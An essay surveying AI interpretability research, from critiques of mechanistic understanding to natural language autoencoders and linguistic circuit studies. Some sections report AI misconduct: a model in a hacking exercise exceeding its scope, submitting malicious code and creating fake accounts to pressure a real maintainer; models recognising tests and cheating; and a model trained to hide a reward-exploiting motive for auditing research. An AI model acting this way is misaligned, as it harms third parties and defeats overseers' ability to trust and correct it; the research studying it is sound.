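In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that people can fully understand a large model. They point out that a leading model's weights take up terabytes. People can keep only a little in mind at once, so an explanation they could work with might have to fit into a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. That would mean compressing the model by a factor of roughly a billion. If this were possible, they argue, the developers probably wouldn't have needed such a large model.

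In a 2018 interview, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, discussed a network that recognises pedestrians. He said that if simple rules could tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem long ago.

A short explanation can sometimes replace a huge amount of data. A table of all the sums of two numbers below a million would have a trillion entries, but nobody who can add needs it. Hendrycks and Hiscott could reply that a calculator doesn't need the table either, whereas a language model has to store many facts that no rule generates, such as the capital of each country. But we could explain how a model looks up a capital without listing all the capitals. And no single person has to know the whole explanation, just as no single engineer knows every part of an airliner that a team understands together.

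Hinton's remark excludes simple rules, but not more complicated explanations. Researchers needed far more than a paragraph to explain the curve detector in InceptionV1, for example.

Hendrycks and Hiscott make a better point, which is that shortened explanations tend to leave out rare cases, and a model's dangerous behaviour may be rare. A librarian who understands the catalogue perfectly still won't know that someone has put one book on the wrong shelf. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Bob Rehder, a professor at New York University, who warns that people looking for explanations search for general patterns and may overlook exceptions.

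### Systems with no shortcut

Park applied the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility when he suggested that people might be unable to predict an advanced AI without running it. Even a system with simple, fully known rules can have this property.

One of Wolfram's examples starts with a single black cell in the middle of a row of white cells. At each step, a cell becomes black if exactly one of two conditions is true. The first is that its left neighbour is black, and the second is that the cell itself or its right neighbour is black. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the pattern grows from 1 to 111, then to 11001, then to 1101111. The colour of the middle cell soon appears to change at random. Wolfram found no formula for it, so to learn its colour after a thousand steps he had to work through all thousand.

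We can still prove some things about this system without running it. The colour of a cell depends only on itself and its two neighbours, so black can spread by at most one cell per step. After a thousand steps, every cell more than a thousand places from the middle must still be white. If a black cell that far out were dangerous, we could guarantee that none would appear in that time, even though we couldn't predict the pattern.

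Developers can find out how a model responds to one request by running it. But they can't run it on every possible request, so they would need to prove a general claim, such as that it never gives working instructions for a nerve agent. Nobody knows how to write such a proof for a large language model, although irreducibility doesn't make one impossible. In January 2026, ARC's researchers were still struggling to explain a network with 432 weights.

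### Neuroscience on a microchip

Hendrycks and Hiscott also compare models to people, who often can't explain their own decisions. A driver may have no idea why she chose one parking space over the one next to it. But a driver can't observe her own neurons, whereas researchers can record every number in a model. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) investigated how much such complete access helps in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*

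Jonas and Kording simulated a chip from early Apple and Atari machines while it ran the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. The chip had about 3,500 transistors, and they could record every one at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do with the neurons of a human brain. They also knew what a correct explanation would look like, because engineers had designed the chip. They then studied it with the methods that neuroscientists use on brains.

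Neuroscientists often learn what a part of the brain does by seeing what an animal can no longer do without it. Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from the chip and checked whether each game would still start. For nearly half of the transistors, removal made no difference, and for about as many it stopped all three games. For the remaining few hundred, it stopped only one or two. The transistors that stopped only *Donkey Kong* do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that *Donkey Kong* happened to need in a way the other games did not. A neuroscientist might have concluded from the same results that they were *Donkey Kong* transistors.

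Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. They found some, although none has anything to do with brightness as such. Other methods detected real features of the chip, such as its clock signal. But none of the methods revealed how the chip carries out a program one instruction at a time.

Complex systems may still be possible to understand, since the chip does have a full explanation. But the study shows that people can have perfect data, change whatever they like and still reach a wrong explanation. Researchers who switch off part of a language model and see one ability disappear could make the same mistake. They can reduce the risk by testing their explanation on something new. Anyone who tried a fourth game might have noticed that it needed the "*Donkey Kong* transistors" too. Researchers did this kind of test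 on their account of how Claude adds.

### Google DeepMind's disappointment with sparse autoencoders

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record. They list several methods that looked promising until researchers tested them more carefully:

- Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a network. In 2020, researchers found that some of these maps barely changed when they replaced whole layers of the network with random numbers, so the maps can't have shown what the network had learned.
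- In 2021, researchers looked for the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, and found a clear pattern. With a different collection of sentences, the pattern disappeared.
- In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a model with 70 billion weights that handled one task. When they changed the format of the task slightly, those parts explained less of what the model did.

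Sparse autoencoders are the most important item on the list. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on them, hoping to translate any activation into features that people could understand. The team mainly measured how accurately it could rebuild an activation from a small number of features. Accuracy improved, but the researchers didn't know how much they needed or what they could do with it.

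The researchers learned more by using the sparse autoencoders' features for practical tasks. They expected a classifier built from a few understandable features to work better on unfamiliar text than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. The sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They also gave poor results when the researchers tried to make a model forget something.

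In March 2025 the team announced that it would give this research lower priority. It still considers sparse autoencoders powerful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model knows any facts about a person.

In December 2025 the team announced a broader change. It had been trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and was disappointed by its own progress and other people's. It gave several reasons why a full account still seemed far away. Features can be spread over several layers. Sparse autoencoders still rebuild activations with significant errors that show no sign of going away. When researchers switch off one part of a model, later parts may compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the first part did. Newer models may also write thousands of words and use other software, so explaining how a model picks one token is only a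 small part of explaining what it does.

The team also saw new opportunities, because recent models recognise tests and cheat on tasks, which lets researchers study problems that were once hypothetical. The team decided to work on problems that matter for the safety of very capable AI, find a measurable task that stands in for each one, and try the simplest methods first. It wants this work to produce useful results within about ten years.

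The team admits that success on a stand-in task can be misleading. A lie detector might score perfectly by recognising explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" and still miss a model that deceives people more subtly.

The team doesn't rule out that reverse-engineering whole models could succeed with more time and money. It regards such research as one bet among several, and argues that researchers can do useful work even if this one fails.

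### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

One reader of Google DeepMind's announcement objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity. The reader wrote that Newton could not have predicted how his mechanics would change the world, least of all before he invented it. This may be true, but it doesn't help us predict which of today's open-ended projects will succeed. It is also little comfort to someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years.

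In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the older aim of fully understanding how models work. He argues that understanding mechanisms is particularly useful when several explanations fit a model's behaviour equally well. For example, an honest model and one waiting for a chance to deceive people might give identical answers. Gao compares full understanding to a debugger, which lets programmers follow a program step by step instead of guessing from its output.

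Gao and his colleagues also tried to make models easier to understand by training small language models in which most of the weights had to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. One model learned to close quoted text in Python, a programming language, with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The researchers could describe its whole method. An early layer detects quotation marks and records which kind they are. At the end of the text, attention finds the opening mark and copies its kind, and the model outputs the matching mark. The model could still do this when they deleted the rest of the network, but not when they deleted only these connections.

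This account has almost no gaps, unlike the account of how Claude adds. But it covers a very easy task in a small model, and models built to be understandable need far more computing power to run than ordinary ones of the same ability. Google DeepMind's team sees no sign that building them will become efficient enough for the most capable systems.

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt agrees with the pragmatists that researchers need measurable tasks, and with Gao that models combine simple steps in complicated ways. In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), he proposes training an AI assistant to understand models for us. Researchers would give it tasks that it can do well only if it has learned something about a model's internals, such as predicting the effect of switching off a certain neuron. They could improve the assistant with more data and computing power, which fits the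 Bitter Lesson.

Steinhardt's group has built an early version with two parts. One part turns a model's activations into a short list of concepts. The other uses only that list to answer questions about what the model will do. People can read the list too, so they can check what the answers depend on.

This would avoid the problem that no person can take in a terabyte, since only the assistant would need to understand the whole model. But the assistant would itself be a trained model that nobody fully understands. People could check its predictions only in the situations they test, so they would again have to assume that good results carry over to new situations.

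Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend what they call a top-down approach, rather than concluding that nobody should build capable models. It involves studying patterns of activity across many neurons and changing them, for example to make a model more honest. They compare this to forecasting the weather without following every molecule. Steering vectors work in much the same way as the top-down approach.

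Nanda also thinks partial understanding is worth having. In May 2025 he argued that interpretability won't reliably find deception but can still be one layer of defence among several. How much a second layer helps depends on whether it misses the same cases as the first. Suppose one monitor reads a model's outputs and misses 10 per cent of deceptive actions, while another reads its activations and misses 30 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 3 per cent of deceptive actions will get past both. If the second monitor misses everything the first one misses, it adds nothing. Reading activations is promising because a model could keep something out of its written output that still shows up in its activations. But even a 3 per cent miss rate would be too high if a single failure were catastrophic.

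### Putting activations into words

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, are an attempt to read a model's activations without first explaining its mechanisms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained them on large amounts of ordinary text by repeating these steps:

1. Run the model on a text and record the activation at one token, from a layer in the middle or later part of the model.
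2. Give this activation to a second copy of the model, which writes a description of it.
3. Give only the description to a third copy, which tries to rebuild the activation.
4. Measure the error, which is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation. Adjust the third copy to make the error smaller, and reward the second for descriptions that lead to small errors.

Suppose again that activations were three numbers, for formality, money and cooking. The average activation is (2, 1, 1), and one token in a letter to a bank has the activation (4, 2, 0). The second copy describes it as "a formal letter about money". From this description, the third copy rebuilds the activation as (4, 1, 0). The error is 0² + 1² + 0² = 1. Using the average instead would have given an error of 2² + 1² + 1² = 6. The description therefore recovered 1 − 1/6, or 83 per cent, of what distinguished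 this activation from the average.

The researchers used the same measure, but averaged the errors over many activations. At first the second copy wrote nonsense because it had never been given an activation in place of a word, so they began by training both copies on summaries of the text up to that token. The descriptions then recovered 30 to 40 per cent, and further training raised this to 60 to 80 per cent.

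Google DeepMind had found that accurate rebuilding doesn't guarantee useful features. It doesn't guarantee true descriptions either, because the two copies could use a code in which words don't have their ordinary meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the rebuilt activations only slightly less accurate, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

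The descriptions have already helped explain a real fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model began its answer and before anything in the message pointed to Russia. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and then found examples in which the request had been translated into English but the answer had not.

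The researchers could also use descriptions to change the model's behaviour. When Opus 4.6 had to continue a poem after a line ending in "grab it", the description of its activation at the end of that line suggested the model was planning to rhyme it with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. This worked about half the time, and the model then usually ended the next line with "mouse" or "house". The description must therefore have captured something the model was using.

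### Invented explanations

Many of the details in the descriptions are false. One description attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that didn't contain it. Another, of a text about Korean historical records, named a source that wasn't in the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions' general themes were right more often than their details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several tokens. On average, deleting a true claim from a description made the rebuilt activation worse than deleting a false one did, but this difference was too unreliable for checking a single claim.

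They could discover all this because anyone can check a claim about a text against the text itself. There is no such check for a claim about what a model is thinking, so the researchers look for other evidence, such as the training data in the Russian case, before they trust one.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies this approach to evaluation awareness. In a test of destructive actions while programming, the descriptions suggested that the model suspected it was being tested in 16 per cent of cases, although it never said so. The figure was 26 per cent on a well-known set of programming problems and below 1 per cent in real conversations. The figures also moved as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from thinking about tests, and tended to fall when they made tests more realistic. This is good evidence that the descriptions reflect something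 real. But the percentages are not the model's own estimate of the chance that it is being tested, and they depend on how many tokens the researchers sample.

The method can also miss things. In the test that tempts a model to blackmail an engineer, the model's responses mentioned suspicion of a test more often than the descriptions did. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, and even the descriptions of tokens next to an open statement of suspicion often didn't mention it. Describing every token would take a lot of computation, because the tool writes hundreds of tokens for each one.

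### Looking for a hidden motive

Researchers can test how well a tool detects hidden motives by training a model to have one. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of preference models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. These models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, for example, and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained Haiku to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it did so to get high scores from the preference model.

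Four teams investigated the model without knowing what its motive was. Three had access to the weights and the training data, and all three found the motive within three days. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. This suggests that talking to a model may not be enough. But because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, we can't tell from this comparison whether they needed to look inside the model.

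Later research with AI agents as auditors raised doubts about that. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on data without the invented documents. The autoencoder may have helped mainly by letting the agents search the training data for incriminating text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained their tools only on general text, and gave some of their agents no training data to search. These agents found the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when they had natural language autoencoders, and in less than 3 per cent when they didn't, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations, and found a mention of known biases of preference models.

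This shows that people can sometimes read a hidden motive from a model's activations without knowing the mechanism behind it. But the agents failed more than 85 per cent of the time, even though they knew there was something to find. If each attempt had a 13 per cent chance of success, ten independent attempts would include at least one success about 75 per cent of the time. An auditor who didn't know the answer would then have to work out which of the ten reports was right.

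Earlier research also helped the researchers choose where to look. They read a layer just before the middle of the model, where a feature for these biases had already been found. The output of autoencoders for a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not the motive that connected them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to choose.

When the agents could search the early training documents, they often found the fictional study almost immediately. This worked better than reading the model's activations, and the autoencoders gave them no further advantage.

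### What Mythos 5 believed

In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reported that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

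To judge the model's behaviour, we would like to know whether it believed the maintainer was real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe how AISI recreated the exercise in a simulation to study this. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other models from different companies, but the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

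These results leave at least two possibilities. The model may have believed its own bad reasoning while it worked and reconsidered only when someone asked. Or it may have recognised that the person could be real and written an excuse. We can't tell which from its written reasoning, because a model can describe a process it didn't use, as Claude did when it explained how it adds.

Evidence from inside the model could help, for example if its activations represented the maintainer as a real person while its written reasoning described the maintainer as simulated. Lindsey lists this incident among those his team has put effort into investigating, and says such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

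But access to the internals did not settle every question about the incident. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same kind of exercise, but their output also more often included statements that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains the improvement. The same problem had arisen with Claude Sonnet 4.5 a year earlier.

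Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence about a model even if the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a simulation. Testers can follow this advice without finding out what the model really believed.

### Anthropic's change of priorities and the 2027 target

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of direction in December 2026, a year after Google DeepMind did. Lindsey writes that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but he puts more emphasis than Google DeepMind did on how urgently people need the tools. This is partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Developers also have to investigate incidents like the one at AISI and predict how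 their training will affect a model's behaviour.

Researchers have made more progress on tools that put activations into words than on a complete account of how models work. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deployment, but they take too much compute for large-scale monitoring during training. The company is also working on other tools for reading activations, such as the Jacobian lens, which lists concepts that a model represents in its middle layers.

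Two of the leading teams in the field no longer make a full account their main goal, though neither has shown that one is impossible. Meanwhile, their companies continue to develop more capable models. Anyone who believes that only a full account would make these models safe therefore has more reason to oppose building them than in 2025, when Amodei described the race between interpretability and model intelligence.

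Amodei set a less demanding target, that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. People might achieve that without a full account of how models work, so the team's new priorities could help. But the target still looks far off in December 2026. In the audits without training data, agents with natural language autoencoders found a planted motive in at most 15 per cent of attempts. That figure comes from one artificial case in an older, smaller model, and real problems could be easier or harder to find.

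## Why explaining a language model may require a theory of language

Even researchers with perfect tools for reading a model's internals might be unable to explain what they saw, because they would also need to know what the parts are there to do. Bill Benzon, an independent scholar who writes about literature and cognition, makes this point by comparing a language model to a car engine. His argument goes roughly like this:

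1. To explain the parts of a machine, people need to know what the machine is for and how its parts could contribute to that.
2. They know both about a car engine. It turns the wheels, and the wheels move the car.
3. A language model's job is to produce language.
4. Nobody has an agreed account of how language works. Linguists disagree about syntax, and they know even less about how sentences make up a story or a repair manual.
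5. Therefore, people who look inside a model without a theory of language will see many parts interacting but won't be able to say what the parts are doing.

Benzon sees almost no chance of discovering the mechanisms of language just by searching through models. To show how much there is to explain, he points out that *The Cambridge Grammar of the English Language* has 1,860 pages. It describes sentences without explaining what mechanism produces them.

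In his own experiments, Benzon looks for clues in what a model writes. When he typed the single word "Story", ChatGPT wrote about a girl named Lily in a village below a mountain. He also gave it existing stories and asked for new ones with one change he specified. One new story followed the original so closely that a whole paragraph was identical. Benzon takes this as a hint about what to look for inside the model, such as parts that copy earlier text.

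In another experiment, Benzon typed fragments of the Gettysburg Address that span two sentences, such as "long endure. We are". ChatGPT named the speech, but the passages it quoted didn't contain the fragment he had typed. It can't have found the words the way a word processor's search function would, so he suspects it uses some kind of associative memory.

He assumes that what a model does when it writes somewhat resembles what people do, because it imitates human language so convincingly. He says that without this assumption he would have nothing to think with. But a good imitation doesn't guarantee a similar method. For example, Claude gets the same sums right as a person who carries the 1, but does so without carrying.

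A theory of language can specify which sentences are grammatical and what they mean without describing how a brain produces them, just as Marr could describe what a cash register computes without opening it. Researchers need at least this description of the task, whether or not language models work like people.

We already know a language model's exact task, which is to predict the next token, but this explains little about how the model does it. Similarly, knowing that a chess player's task is to win doesn't explain why she moved her bishop. To explain the move, we need concepts such as a pin or a threat, which are not in the rules of chess.

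### Using linguists' concepts or reinventing them

Futrell and Mahowald, who work on both linguistics and language models, make a more careful case in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2026). They accept that formal linguistics contributed little to building these models, which learn without any grammar built in, but they think people need linguistics to explain what the models have learned. Their reply to 25 commentaries, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), argues that anyone who wants to understand how language works, in a brain or in a model, has to use "constructs from linguistic theory, or else reinvent them".

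They defend this with an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Aliens might be able to predict everything a woman does from the physics of her atoms, yet have no concept of wanting or believing. They would need an enormous calculation to work out that her atoms will move towards a coffee shop, and another to predict what happens if the shop is closed. Someone who knows that she wants coffee can predict both immediately. Dennett calls a concept that allows such shortcuts a real pattern, even if nothing in her brain corresponds neatly to it.

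Futrell and Mahowald think the subject of a sentence is a real pattern in this sense. A list of neurons might account for every verb a model writes, but a reader who didn't notice that these neurons track the subject wouldn't understand why the model writes "are" in one sentence and "is" in another.

Their defence creates a problem for anyone who wants to control a language model. If a real pattern doesn't have to match any particular mechanism, researchers could have the right concept and still find nothing inside the model to change.

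Their own historical comparison also suggests that theory need not come first. In principle, Newton's mechanics covered everything in a steam engine. But Carnot needed a new concept to analyse engines, and it later developed into entropy, one of the most basic ideas in physics. Linguists may likewise get new concepts from studying language models, and the theory Benzon wants might then come out of the research he expects to fail without it.

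### "The keys to the cabinet are"

The best way to see what a linguistic concept contributes is to follow one through an experiment. In English, a verb agrees with its subject, which isn't always the nearest noun. We say "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", although "cabinet" is closer to the verb. The concept of a subject leads to an experiment as follows:

1. If the model keeps track of the subject, it has to store whether the subject is singular or plural, carry this past "cabinet", and use it to choose the verb.
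2. Some of its activations should therefore differ between "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" in a way that determines the verb.
3. Researchers can record these activations while the model reads the sentence with "keys", and insert them while it reads the one with "key".
4. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now continue "The key to the cabinet" with "are", although every word it has read is the same as before.

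Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) did this with Pythia-1b, an open model with about a billion weights, in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They found ten neurons that pass on whether the subject is singular or plural, one attention head that carries this information to the end of the text, and eight neurons that then affect the choice of verb. They divided the probability of the right verb by that of the wrong one and averaged the logarithm of this ratio. The last column converts the average back into an ordinary ratio.

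| What the researchers changed | Average log ratio | Right verb compared with wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +3.48 | 32 times as probable |
| Replaced the activations of these parts with averages | +0.76 | 2 times as probable |
| Inserted their activations from the other sentence | −2.29 | a tenth as probable |
| Replaced the noun itself | −3.48 | a thirty-second as probable |

Inserting the activations had 83 per cent of the effect of changing the noun, since (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 0.83. The results were similar for sentences with relative clauses and for sentences from Wikipedia. But the account is incomplete, because other parts of the model also carry some of the information, the researchers chose a few of the neurons by hand, and the same parts didn't explain sentences with an added adverb.

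Yao and colleagues also looked at earlier versions of the model, saved during training. The model had learned agreement after about 2 per cent of its training, when it relied mainly on two attention heads in the last layer. By the end, it relied mainly on a different head in an earlier layer, although its behaviour had hardly changed. Anyone who had explained the early version head by head would have had to start again. The statement that the verb depends on the subject's number remained true throughout, as we would expect if the subject is a real pattern.

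Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, had already done a similar experiment, changing the verbs that the language model BERT chose by altering how it represented the subject's number. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, found that a single direction in the activations largely controls agreement in each of six models, the largest with 32 billion weights.

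Schiffman reversed the activations along this direction and changed nothing else. After "The key next to the cabinets", the probability of "is" fell from 0.51 to 0.01, and the probability of "are" rose from 0.06 to 0.75. When he did the same throughout longer texts, GPT-2 Medium wrote that "all men is created equal". Models also confused "has" and "have", although he had used only "is", "are", "was" and "were" to find the direction. The direction therefore seems to represent grammatical number more generally.

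These experiments needed a linguistic concept, but hardly a theory. Every school grammar explains what a subject is, and linguists' disagreements about syntax made no difference to the results. Schiffman also found that his direction largely overlaps with the one researchers get by subtracting the average activations for one set of sentences from those for another, which is the simplest way to make a steering vector. Even this method requires someone to know that the two sets should differ in whether the subject is singular or plural.

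The school concept of a subject is also neater than what models learn. Futrell and Mahowald describe research in which BERT represented some words as more subject-like than others. The dog in "The dog chased the cat" would be a clearer subject than the dog in "The dog slept". Models also make more mistakes when another noun comes between the subject and the verb. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) suggests that they may rely on more specific patterns instead of one general rule. A developer who assumed that the model follows the rule would not predict these mistakes.

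### Questions and missing objects

Linguists' more theoretical claims can be useful too. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", although it comes before the verb. Linguists call "who" a filler and the empty place after "liked", where the object would normally be, a gap. "It was the boy that the man liked" and "Actually, the boy, the man liked" also have a filler and a gap. Many linguists think these sentences share an underlying structure, although they look quite different.

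Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether language models treat them alike. They used seven constructions and wrote pairs of sentences for each. For example, "I know who the man liked" can end there, but "I know that the man liked" needs an object, such as "him". They then looked for a direction in the activations that makes the difference. If s is the activation from the sentence with a filler, b the one from the sentence without, and a the direction, written as a vector of length 1, they replaced b with

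b + ((s − b) · a) a

This makes b match s along the direction a and leaves the rest of b unchanged. Suppose a is (0.6, 0.8, 0), s is (5, 5, 1) and b is (5, 0, 2). The dot product with a is 7 for s and 3 for b, so we add 4 times a to b and get (7.4, 3.2, 2). The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and trained only a, so that this change would make the model end the sentence without an object.

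Researchers could find a direction using one construction and test it on another. If the constructions share a mechanism, applying a direction learned from questions to "It was clear that the man liked" should make the model put a full stop where it would otherwise have put an object.

To measure the effect, they took the logarithm of the ratio between the original continuation's probability and the new one's before the change, and added the logarithm of the reverse ratio afterwards. If "him" was twice as probable as a full stop before, and the full stop was four times as probable as "him" afterwards, the effect is log 2 + log 4, or about 2.1.

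Directions transferred between constructions, with significantly larger effects than on two control tasks. One was agreement, which also links distant words but has no gap. The other used sentences that can end after the verb for a different reason, because a verb such as "ran" doesn't need an object. If the researchers had merely found a direction for "put a full stop here", it should have worked on those sentences too.

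Some of the results didn't fit the usual theory. Transfer was stronger when both fillers were people or both were things, a distinction linguists don't normally consider part of the structure. Transfer also depended on the construction, and directions learned from single-clause sentences generally transferred poorly to longer ones.

In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) repeated part of the study on a small model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child has heard by age 12. They compared questions such as "What did the student read?" with topicalisation, a rare pattern in which the object comes first, as in "The book, the student read." They consider an effect above 8 strong.

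| Direction learned from | Tested on | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Questions | 10.6 |
| Topicalisation | Topicalisation | 9.8 |
| Topicalisation | Questions | 7.8 |
| Questions | Topicalisation | 6.2 |

Desai and Nair expected more transfer from the common construction to the rare one than the reverse, but found the opposite. After about 10 million words the effects were still only around 3, whereas children show signs of understanding such sentences at 18 months. They conclude that the model learns something shared between the constructions, but that it needs far more input than a child and learns patterns less general than those linguists propose.

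The researchers trained the direction a to produce the result they wanted, so they might have found such a direction in any model. Futrell and Mahowald warn in their reply that a flexible enough method can find structure that isn't there. The control tasks make this less likely here, but don't rule it out.

The researchers would have had no reason to move activations from a question into "It was clear that the man liked" without the idea that the two patterns are related. They used the theory to choose what to test, then learned from the model's behaviour where the theory was too simple.

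### Whether models tell us about human language

Linguists also argue about the reverse question, whether language models can teach us anything about human language. The answer matters for Benzon's argument because he assumes that models resemble people, and that assumption would be much less useful if models could learn any pattern equally well.

According to Futrell and Mahowald, Noam Chomsky and two colleagues argued in 2023 that models are too different from people, and learn from too much data, to be relevant. A related objection is that neural networks can approximate almost anything. Ptolemy could predict the movements of the planets by adding more and more circles to their orbits, but he could have done the same for almost any other movements, so his success didn't show how planets really move. Similarly, if a model could learn languages that no human could, we would learn little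 about English from the fact that the model had learned it.

The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi took the opposite view the same year in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*. On this view, linguists should rebuild their theory on language models, the only systems besides people that can use language well. Some linguists objected, for instance in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023).

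Futrell and Mahowald reject both positions. They think models show how a system can learn grammar with little built-in knowledge of language, but they don't think this replaces a description of the grammar. Some of their critics doubt that their view really lies between the two positions. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, supports Futrell and Mahowald and calls it unscientific to judge models by how well they fit one particular theory.

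Researchers can test whether models can learn anything equally well. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) created artificial languages by changing English text according to fixed rules that no human language seems to follow. One rule shuffled the words of each sentence in a complicated but predictable way. Another put an agreement marker exactly four tokens away from the verb. They then trained models with GPT-2's architecture on the original and altered texts. Futrell and Mahowald, who co-wrote the paper, report that the models consistently learned real English faster.

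The critics dispute what this shows. Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell say that only two of the impossible languages were harder than English, but Futrell and Mahowald deny this. Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the study didn't compare impossible languages with ones whose rules refer to constituents, the phrases that make up a sentence. Counting four tokens might be hard for a model, but placing a marker after a whole phrase might be no easier.

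The models may also have learned English faster because many of the alterations separated words that help to predict each other, such as "brown" and "box" in "big brown box". A model trained to predict the next token learns more easily when the useful words are nearby. Human languages also tend to keep such words together, so models and people may share this preference, but they could share it without sharing a grammar.

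A model could also learn exactly what a person learns and still process it differently. The linguist Philip Resnik compares this to sharks and dolphins, which both hunt fish, though sharks can sense electric fields and dolphins listen for echoes. Futrell and Mahowald answer that dolphin scientists could learn a lot from sharks whose brains they could examine. They also expect different systems to solve hard problems in similar ways, because few solutions meet all the requirements. By this reasoning, Claude's strange way of adding is weak evidence that it processes language differently from people, since there are many ways to add two small numbers.

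Benzon's argument would be weakened most if Resnik is right, because it relies on models resembling people. The experiments on agreement would be unaffected. A dolphin that knows a shark is chasing fish could predict where the shark will go without knowing how it finds them.

### Explanations that needed no theory of language

Researchers have explained some parts of language models without linguistics. In 2021, Anthropic's researchers discovered induction heads by working through the mathematics of very small models. If "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared in a text, these attention heads help the model to predict "Dursley" after another "Mrs". Two heads in different layers do this together. At the first "Dursley", the earlier head adds to the activations the information that the previous token was "Mrs". At the next "Mrs", the later head attends to the position with this information and makes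 "Dursley" more probable as the next token.

The same heads also continue repeated sequences of random tokens, which have no grammar or meaning. To understand why this helps a model, we only need to know that texts often repeat themselves. Induction heads are therefore a counterexample to the claim that, without a theory of language, we can't explain any part of a model by inspecting it. They don't refute Futrell and Mahowald, who are discussing linguistic behaviour and list induction heads among the successes of interpretability.

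Models also use categories that no linguist has named. Researchers found a feature for 6 plus 9 that is active in both sums and journal citations, and a neuron that contributes "John" to texts about the Gospel and about password cracking. They understood both by looking at what activated them and what they changed. Even in the study of agreement, Yao and colleagues found neurons that seem to make the correct verb less probable, which a theory of grammar would give us no reason to expect.

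If Futrell and Mahowald said that researchers who discover such categories are reinventing linguistics, or adding to it, their claim would become hard to dispute, because any concept that explains how a model uses language would count as linguistic. The claim is more informative if it means that existing linguistic concepts save researchers a lot of work, and the studies of agreement and gaps support this.

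Schiffman's research shows that people can discover how a network does a task without a theory, but still need one to specify some tasks. His method recovered the rotating pattern by which small networks do modular addition, although he hadn't specified what kind of pattern to look for. But he did have to specify the task. He writes that in a model with many abilities, researchers have to begin with a precise question about one of them. This is easy for addition or agreement, but for telling a story it would mean saying what makes a story go right or wrong, which is roughly the theory that Benzon says we don't have.

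### Whether linguistics has improved control

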